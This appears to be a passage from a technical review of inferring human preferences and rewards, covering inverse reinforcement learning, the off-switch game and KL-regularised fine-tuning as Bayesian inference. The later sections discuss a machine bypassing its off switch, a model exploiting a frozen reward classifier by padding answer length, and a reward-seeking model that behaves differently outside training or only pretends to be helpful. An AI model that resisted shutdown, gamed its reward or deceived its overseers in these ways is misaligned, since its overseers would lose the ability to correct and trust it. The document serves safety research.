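Here C is the preference distribution and m is the agent's model of the world, including its initial beliefs. For each candidate combination of C and m, the observer works out what the agent would have believed after each observation, how it would have scored its plans, and how likely it would have been to act as it did.

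In reward-based models, too, beliefs can be hard to separate from wants. Suppose two versions of the earlier caregiver each have two steps left and a temperature of 5, cannot see whether the baby is hungry, and start at even odds that it is. The first loses 10 points for each step the baby is hungry but thinks crying is unrelated to hunger. The second loses 6.1 points per hungry step but interprets crying correctly. After hearing crying, both feed the baby 52% of the time. After silence, the first still feeds it 52% of the time, and the second 34%. An observer who watched them only when the baby cried could not tell which caregiver misunderstood crying and which was less concerned about hunger.

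Precision and preferences are also easy to confuse. If someone picks a familiar outcome A over a familiar outcome B 73% of the time, the precision times the difference in log preference is 1. The person might have a moderate preference and a precision of 1, or a weak preference and a precision of 4. Active inference gives the observer a second measurement, because it fixes the value of information relative to preferences. In the earlier coin-and-cup example, the odds of lifting the cup instead of looking at the uninformative screen were 2^γ, where γ is the precision. Someone who lifts it two thirds of the time has a precision of 1, so their preference distribution makes A about 2.7 times as probable as B. Someone who lifts it 94% of the time has a precision of 4, and the ratio is only about 1.3. These estimates assume that people value information at exactly the rate in the theory. Someone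 who likes looking at coins would also lift the cup, but they would keep lifting it after they knew what was there.

Researchers in psychiatry use this kind of inversion for *computational phenotyping*, describing each patient by the model parameters that best explain the patient's choices in a task. Philipp Schwartenbeck and Karl Friston published a worked example based on active inference in 2016. Two patients may choose equally erratically, one because of weak preferences and the other because of low precision, and a clinician might want to treat them differently. To check whether a task can distinguish such cases, researchers can simulate people with known parameters and see whether the fitting procedure recovers those parameters.

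In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) address the narrower problem of learning an expert's preferences without estimating its beliefs or precision. They train a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations to predict what the expert will see next, and use this prediction as the preference distribution. A new agent receives a reward equal to the log preference for each observation plus an information gain. The preferences can change during the task, which helps in the mountain-car problem, where the car must first back away from the goal to gain speed.

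In that problem, agents with learned preferences succeeded, while agents with a fixed preference for the goal learned little. The method also did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on mountain car and cart-pole, although the older method had to use a coarse grid of states. Directly copying the expert's actions worked about as well as the new method on mountain car and better on cart-pole. The information term made no significant difference. Shin and colleagues treat whatever the expert sees next as something the expert wants. This is reasonable for a skilled controller in a simple task, but people often see things they don't want, as commuters do when they get stuck in traffic jams.

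### Reward models from human comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the usual formula from random utility with Gumbel shocks:

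$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_1)+\exp r(x,y_2)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a rationality parameter of 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The A/B example therefore applies here, with raters' votes in place of one person's choices.

Fixing the parameter at 1 means that the learned scores also reflect how consistent the raters are. If one answer is worth 1 more than another and all raters have a β of 5, the model learns a difference of 5. If half of the raters toss a coin instead, the preferred answer wins 75% of the time and the learned difference drops to 1.1, even though the answers have not changed.

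Comparisons are easier to use than demonstrations because the rater chooses between two known options. Someone who writes a model answer has in effect chosen it over every other possible text, so the likelihood contains a sum over all of them. Zeng and colleagues point out that the demonstration model also assumes that the person considered all these texts. In language generation, however, the result of adding a word to a text doesn't depend on chance, so the maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy methods coincide.

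### Learning a language model's reward from demonstrations

Developers ordinarily use demonstrations for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce the example answers and yields no explicit reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) presents PARED, a method that extracts a reward from the same examples. PARED describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of several topics, and length. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to learn to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers. An answer's reward is the log of the probability, according to the classifier, that it is a demonstration. As the model improves, PARED retrains the classifier on the model's latest answers. As in maximum entropy methods, training moves the features of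 the model's answers towards those of the demonstrations.

The main experiments used demonstrations written for either adults or children. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with those of the model they started from. The table shows how often the trained model won, leaving out ties. "Scores alone" means training directly on the average of helpfulness and harmlessness. Direct preference optimisation learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

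| Training | Qwen 3B, 4,000 examples | Qwen 3B, 500 examples | Gemma 4B, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, then scores alone | 73.8% | – | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% |

PARED improved both models after they had been fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, so the inferred reward added something that imitating them had not. Its lead over direct preference optimisation is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap. A larger language model also supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so the reward does not depend on the demonstrations alone. On Qwen, learning the feature weights worked much better than maximising those scores, but on Gemma it worked worse.

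Such a small reward model has the advantage that a developer can read its weights. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it, its weights favoured long answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model exploited this, and its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), while its win rate fell to 58.1%. Regularly retraining the classifier kept the average near 648 tokens. Removing length from the frozen classifier's features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7%, compared with 84.6% for the retrained classifier.

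Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from the language models GPT-5.1 and, in a further test, DeepSeek-V3.2. Human demonstrations would probably vary more in style and quality, and these experiments do not test whether eight features would be enough to learn from them.

### Recovering the reward of a trained model

An auditor may want to know what a language model learned to pursue. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning can identify this when the true reward is known. They trained small models (135 to 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each type of model, they then collected 20,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from before this training and one from after, and looked for a reward function that scores the later answer higher.

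*Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning* focuses on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It learns a correction to the reward from these pairs alone, and requires a wider gap between their scores. The maximum entropy version sets this requirement by lowering the temperature, which amounts to assuming a higher β for the difficult pairs than for the easy ones. The method can also use toxicity labels, if available, to find more errors.

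When the researchers retrained an original model with the recovered reward, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. The recovered reward was also better than the standard method's reward at recognising toxicity in online comments. Of 10,000 comments, it correctly classified 1,001 that the standard method's reward got wrong, while the reverse was true for 457.

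An audit, however, depends on how close the recovered reward is to the true one. The table shows results for the maximum entropy versions on a 410-million-parameter model. The first measure is how well the reward separates preferred from rejected answers (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The second is its distance from the true reward after adjusting for scale (lower is better).

| Method | Separation | Distance from true reward |
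|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward, but by their own figures it is the furthest away, even though it separates the answers best. The version with labels comes closer than the standard method, but an auditor can use it only after deciding to look for toxicity.

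Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They prove that stricter requirements on the difficult pairs leave fewer reward functions that fit, and conclude that the result is less ambiguous. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. Some of the difficult pairs may be close because the two answers are about equally toxic, and requiring a wide margin between them would then rule out the true reward.

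## Can behaviour reveal what someone wants?

Many reward functions may fit a person's behaviour, even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and understands how they turn wants into actions. If the observer is wrong about how the person turns wants into actions, the best-fitting reward may not be the person's own, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the error. Watching the person in new circumstances can narrow down the rewards that fit, but it cannot by itself show which choices are mistakes. Every method of inferring rewards therefore has to make some assumption about which choices are mistakes.

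### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described *potential shaping*, a way to change a reward function without changing behaviour. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The gain on entering a state cancels the loss on leaving it. All paths from the same starting point therefore change in value by the same amount, so the choice between them stays the same.

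Suppose a commuter can be in one of three states: home, park or office. The commuter can go straight to the office or walk through the park, which takes one step longer. The discount factor is 0.9, the park has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 6 | 6 |
| Home to park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Park to office | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

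Under R the commuter enjoys the walk from the park to the office, and under R′ the commuter enjoys getting to the park. Both rewards total 9 for the park route and 6 for the direct route. Under either reward, an optimal commuter takes the park route, and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 takes it 95% of the time.

The two rewards can lead to different choices when circumstances change. If a helper plans with a discount factor of 0.5, the park route is worth only 5 under R, so the helper chooses the direct route. Under R′ the park route is still worth 9. A second example is that the gate between the park and the office closes, so the only way out of the park is back home. The formula gives this new move a reward of −10 under R′, but nobody has seen the commuter make it. If an observer assumes a reward of 0 instead, the resulting reward function favours walking back and forth between home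 and the park indefinitely.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward under the three usual models of choice. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and *redistribution*, which changes the rewards of an action's possible results but keeps their average. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so the ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the same environment with the same discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite problems to general state and action spaces.

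Strictly optimal behaviour reveals less. If a commuter always takes the best route, we can't tell whether the second-best is nearly as good or terrible.

The guarantee does not hold in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change at all, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as two rewards can be. This can happen through redistribution. For example, a coin toss that pays 1,000,000 for heads and −999,990 for tails has an average payment of 5, and so does the same toss with the payments swapped. If the chance of heads rises to 50.1%, the averages become about 2,005 and −1,995. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect on shaped rewards.

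Some predictions hold whichever of the fitting rewards is the true one. If someone puts a toll of 4 on the path into the park, the park route falls to 5 under both R and R′, and both predict that the commuter will now go straight to the office. Rawat and Rust report that economists have identified whole classes of such predictions.

Economists also often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, which determines the other rewards if they also know the dynamics and the discount factor. Zeng and colleagues do the same with language models, setting the reward of a reference answer because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. But researchers cannot test such an assumption with the data. Rawat and Rust warn that if it is wrong, the model will still fit past behaviour perfectly but may predict new behaviour badly.

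### Errors in the model of choice

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far the way someone actually chooses can differ from the assumed way before the inferred reward goes wrong. By their stricter standard, the inferred reward must rank all policies as the true reward does. By their weaker one, it must only have the same best policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking right | Errors that leave the best policies right |
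|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong temperature | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description |

Assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. This preserves the ranking of one person's wants, but it matters when weighing them against someone else's. The last column makes Boltzmann rationality look robust because it covers a person who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home, but it does not cover an agent that maximises causal entropy. Suppose one action leads to a single option worth 1, and another leads to a choice of ten options worth 0.9 each. At a temperature of 1, such an agent takes the second action 90% of the time because it offers more options. An observer who assumes Boltzmann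 rationality wrongly concludes that the second action leads to the higher reward.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error would have a small effect, but their later paper shows that the effect may not be small. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way. They prove that, however small the error in the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds for every reward function.

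Suppose a person can have a reward of 90 now, or walk through the park and have 100 one step later. Their choices show that they value the second option 0.5 more than the first. Their true discount factor is 0.9, which makes the delayed reward worth exactly 90, so the walk must be worth 0.5 to them. An observer who assumes 0.91 values the delayed reward at 91 and infers that the walk is worth −0.5, wrongly concluding that the person dislikes it. If the rewards were 900 and 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would lead to the same mistake.

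These are worst cases, and the theorems leave open how often they occur. The inference fails here because the observer is looking for a small preference next to a large delayed reward. Skalse and Abate note that if only one move carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A mistake about it may then do no harm. They also prove that a slight change in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on people who hardly care about anything in the environment. If someone picks A 50.1% of the time, a few chance choices will reverse the apparent preference, but the mistake matters little because the person barely prefers A.

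Experimental results are less severe than the theorems. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried many models of human irrationality and, according to Skalse and Abate, confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors, but also that the errors shrink as the model improves. For any particular application, it is useful to repeat the inference with several plausible discount factors and see whether the conclusion changes.

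### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows nothing in advance about how rational a person is. The observer has to infer both the person's reward and their *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The paper assumes the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

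Suppose a person has a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p with −R produces exactly the same policy as p with R. For example, someone who wants to win at chess and plays well makes the same moves as someone who wants to lose and is equally bad at losing.

Other pairs fit any policy whatever:

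- a planner that ignores the reward and simply follows the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the second pair with both planner and reward reversed.

Any reward fits a person's behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. A machine that tries to serve the person then has no guarantee against serving them badly, because whatever it does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

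When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler pairs does not pick out the right one. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs in the list. So no fitting pair is much simpler than the degenerate ones. Reversing the signs of the true pair also adds little to the length of its program.

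The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. That requirement is fair, although they leave the exact limit on program length to intuition.

A bigger weakness is that "a few more instructions" can make a hypothesis much less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the true pair were the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, it might well be more probable than the degenerate pairs built on top of it. The argument therefore also requires the true pair to be much longer than the shortest one, which Armstrong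 and Mindermann only conjecture.

The paper supports its conjecture informally. Human biases are intricate. For example, seeing irrelevant numbers changes what people will pay, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from mistakes. This shows that the true planner and reward are complicated as a pair, but human behaviour is complicated too, and only the difference in complexity matters. A similar argument would show that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. In the conjecture's favour, there is little reason to expect that the shortest program for a person's behaviour divides into a planner and a reward at all. The conjecture may well be true, but the paper does not establish it.

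The argument for the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the largest value from a list of likes is as long as one that picks the smallest value from the same list with each like turned into a dislike, so simplicity cannot determine whether the reward is R or −R. If a machine gave R and −R equal probability, its expected reward would be zero for every action, and it would have no basis for favouring helpful actions.

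A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a person with β = −1 and the opposite values. The standard methods rule out the second possibility by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, and hardly anyone would object to this one. People disagree about the assumptions needed in other cases, such as that of a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking. Behaviour alone does not show whether smoking or the intention to quit is the mistake.

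Looking inside a person's head might help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want the opposite, for Bob to win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob.

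### Does active inference make the inference easier?

In active inference, the person's beliefs are also unknown, and beliefs and preferences can be reversed together without changing behaviour, much like planners and rewards. Suppose one of two boxes holds an apple and the other a pear. One person thinks the apple is on the left with probability 0.8 and has a preference distribution of 0.8 for apples and 0.2 for pears. Another person has the opposite belief and the opposite preference. At a precision of 1, each opens the left box 70% of the time. The drive for information does not separate the two people, because opening either box reveals where both fruits are. If the boxes were glass, both people would know which fruit they were choosing, and their choices would reveal their different preferences.

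Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Where the reward is obvious, they can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the reward and inferred what the players believed about where to serve. Without an assumption about either beliefs or rewards, a learned reward can reflect things other than what people want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if the model leaves out relevant states, the reward may include people's beliefs and constraints. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), behaviour also only partly determines an agent's model of the world, which limits predictions in new situations.

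A person's drive for information can also mislead an observer. Suppose someone likes two restaurants equally but has never tried one of them, and a visit there would give an information gain of ln 2 (about 0.69). At a precision of 1, they choose the new one two thirds of the time. An observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality infers that they value the new restaurant 0.69 more, and might keep booking it for them after the novelty has gone. If the person does like it that much more and has no interest in information, an observer who assumes active inference wrongly infers that they like both restaurants equally.

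Active inference rules out many shaped rewards, because a single preference distribution over places gives arriving at the office the same preference whether the person came from the park or from home. But an observer using ordinary rewards can impose the same restriction. On balance, active inference makes it harder to infer what someone wants, unless the observer has separate evidence about the person's beliefs and the person values information at the rate the theory assumes.

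### What more evidence can settle

Watching someone in several environments is the best-supported remedy for shaping. In the commuter example, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for going from home to park, park to office and home to office. The observed advantage of the park route gives r₁ + 0.9r₂ − r₃ = 3. If the observer also watches a commuter with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.5, and finds that r₁ + 0.5r₂ − r₃ = −1, subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4r₂ = 4. The walk from the park to the office is therefore worth 10, which is consistent with R but rules out R′.

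Rawat and Rust describe general results of this kind. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons reveals both their rewards and discount factors. These proofs assume that the model of choice is right in every environment. Extra environments do not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the reversed planner and reward still match the behaviour in all of them.

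Learning people's biases from data would address that problem more directly. An observer could watch someone do tasks where the goal is known, work out how they plan, and apply the result to other tasks. This would immediately identify a person with a negative β. But it assumes that the person really has the stated goal and plans the same way in other tasks. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole behavioural model in a separate step from the reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties.

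One kind of feedback can also help correct another. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons to train agents on Atari games. For people, the obvious addition is speech. If a commuter says "I like the walk from the park to the office", an observer who assumes that people mostly mean what they say can choose between R and R′ without further observation. The assumption is necessary because speech is also behaviour, and the reversed person would say the opposite of what they want. It is easier to defend than an assumption about a person's discount factor.

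Inferring a reward requires some assumption about how the agent chooses, so it is better to state that assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that maximum-entropy methods infer a well-defined reward even when their model of choice is wrong, so a precise answer may not be the agent's actual reward.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

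In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the machine never has to settle on one reward. A human and a machine act together and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human may choose actions that teach the machine, and the machine may ask or wait when it is unsure. Researchers now generally call this and related models *assistance games*. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system, AssistanceZero, that gave effective help in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the approach is no longer limited to toy problems.

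Supporters hope that uncertainty will also make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose an action is worth 4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the human allows the action only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the machine does best by leaving the decision to the human. This is the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

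The result depends on how often the human errs and how sure the machine is. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4e, which beats acting as long as e is below 0.45. If the machine is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 3.91 and waiting is worth 3.96 − 4.01e, so the machine waits only if the human errs less than 1.2% of the time. Even with a perfect human, waiting gains only 0.05, and subtracting that much for the human's time would cancel the gain. A machine that learns well therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain.

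A machine's uncertainty about the reward protects people only while the machine gives the true reward a reasonable probability. A machine with a wrong model of how people choose can become confident in the wrong reward, as Smitha Milli and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine serving an irrational person's reward can gain by taking control of that person's choices.

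Private information can also stop a well-meaning machine from deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human who wants to delete some files. Only the human observes whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine observes whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

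| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best joint policy, the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine then bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

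Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. Limited communication can have the same effect. But if the machine can report everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to the human. In this example, if the machine told the human which code it has, the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than acting alone.

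Later work has changed the game in other ways. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the machine preferences about an underlying decision, so the machine's uncertainty comes from learning those preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe machine should let people turn it off, neither block the switch nor press it itself, and otherwise do its job well. Besides uncertainty, this requires that the machine may be unable to rank some options and that some of its goals outweigh any amount of others. *The Oversight Game* studies when a human with limited time should check what the machine is doing, rather than trying to infer the human's reward.

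## Fine-tuning language models as Bayesian updating

A reward model trained on human comparisons is imperfect, so developers who fine-tune a language model on its scores often penalise the language model for moving away from the original model. This *KL-regularised fine-tuning* is KL control with the original model as the default, and it is the most widespread use of control as inference in AI alignment. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best model under this objective is a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward acting as the evidence.

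### The posterior

Treat a whole response x to a prompt as a single action. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives that response, and r(x) its reward. Fine-tuning looks for the model π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty and plays the part of a temperature (it is not the rationality parameter of earlier sections). Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

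$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term of J does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution if an optimality variable has probability exp(r(x)/β), with the rewards shifted so that none exceeds 0. Training a network to maximise J is then variational inference. The optimism problem does not arise, because no chance events occur between choosing the words and producing the response.

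Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The third has a reward of 6 because of a scoring error, and is really worth 0.

| Response | Original probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.29 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.01 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

At β = 1 the three weights are 0.70, 0.29e = 0.79 and 0.01e⁶ = 4.03. They sum to 5.52, so the third response gets probability 4.03/5.52 = 0.73. The second response has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0, so the model's true average reward equals the probability of the second response. Training at β = 1 lowers that average from 0.29 to 0.14, while training at β = 2 raises it to 0.35, which is close to the best that any β can achieve. The developer cannot tell from the scores that β = 2 is better, because they average 4.5 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β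 = 2.

Without the penalty, the best model gives the third response every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse is separate from the problem of wrong rewards. If the third response's reward were corrected to 0, the best model would give the second response every time instead. That might suit a question with one right answer, but a model asked for poems should be able to write more than one. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them scores equally well, so the objective still gives no reason to keep more than one.

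### Direct preference optimisation

Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. But in the Bradley–Terry model of human comparisons, only the difference between two rewards matters, and both responses to a prompt have the same Z. It therefore cancels:

$$P(x_1\text{ preferred to }x_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_1)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(x_2)}{\pi_0(x_2)}\right)$$

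where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). *Direct preference optimisation* adjusts the language model π to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible under this formula. The language model itself takes the place of the reward model, and it does not have to generate text during training. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the KL constraint enters implicitly, through π₀. For example, if raters prefer one of two responses 73% of the time, their rewards differ by 1. If the original model gave both equally often, the fitted model gives the preferred one 2.7 times as often at β = 1 and 7.4 times as often at β = ½.

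*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning, with almost no tuning. It left open how the method behaves when training goes too far. One danger is that training can push the probability of a losing response towards zero. If each pair of responses appears only once in the data, the recorded winner has won every comparison, so under the formula the fit keeps improving as the loser's probability falls, whatever the value of β. Only the limits of the network and the length of training stop this.

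### Choosing a target and sampling from it

Korbak and colleagues generalise from the posterior and divide alignment into two tasks, choosing a target distribution that describes the desired behaviour and producing samples from it. A developer can then ask separately whether the target is wrong and whether the model fails to match it. The target need not use an exponential. For example, to ban curse words, a developer can assign zero probability to every response that contains one and rescale the rest.

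Unlike reinforcement learning, which approximates the target π\*, *rejection sampling* samples from it exactly and needs no training. The original model generates a response, and a program accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If the program rejects the response, the model generates another. In the three-response example, this takes an average of 73 attempts per accepted response at β = 1 and 15 at β = 2. Exact sampling doesn't correct the scoring error, which is in the target, so the third response still appears 73% of the time at β = 1.

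Another method, generative distributional control, trains a network to minimise D_KL(π\* ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two distributions. Korbak and colleagues report that it works about as well as KL-regularised reinforcement learning, although it does not maximise any expected reward. They conclude that distribution matching explains why fine-tuning works and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for it. The first conclusion is well supported, because maximising reward fails without a divergence term, and generative distributional control works without maximising reward. The second is partly a matter of taste, because the reinforcement learning and distribution-matching descriptions of the usual objective are mathematically equivalent.

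They acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β. They also think it does not yet explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula partly explains this. If rewards under the original model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, moving to π\* raises the average by exactly s√(2D), where D is the divergence. But this result compares finished models with different values of β, whereas the experiments followed single models as they trained.

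### Is a fine-tuned model a conditioned predictor?

A pre-trained language model predicts text, conditioned on its prompt. If fine-tuning is also a form of conditioning, then a trained assistant is still a predictor, one that predicts the kind of text that earns reward. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and consider it plausible but uncertain. Whether it is true matters a lot for safety, because developers could try to make a predictor safe by choosing what it predicts, such as the work of careful human researchers. If training has instead produced an agent that pursues reward, there is no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop it from doing so.

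The best argument for the hypothesis is that if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response has some property, such as being helpful, then at β = 1 the posterior π\* is exactly the original model conditioned on that property. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the same identity, with positive feedback from a user as the condition. A smaller β strengthens the evidence, and a larger β weakens it. At β = ½, a response that is three times as likely to be helpful as another gains a factor of nine over it, the same as from two independent pieces of evidence that each favour it by a factor of three. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest building rewards from the logarithms of estimated probabilities where possible, and otherwise keeping them bounded.

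The theorem, however, describes a perfectly trained model's outputs, not how the network produces them. An agent that wanted reward could give the same outputs in training and behave differently elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways such an agent might arise. A network that predicts people must represent how they pursue goals, and training might adapt that ability to choose the network's own outputs. Alternatively, the right condition for the predictor might take more information to encode than an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself what earns reward. They suggest that a KL penalty, or mixing ordinary text prediction into the fine-tuning, could help preserve the predictor.

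Even if a fine-tuned model is a true predictor, it might predict the wrong thing. "A very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward in training, so the reward does not determine which one the model predicts. Rewards inferred from behaviour are ambiguous in the same way, and the ambiguity matters most in situations that training did not cover.

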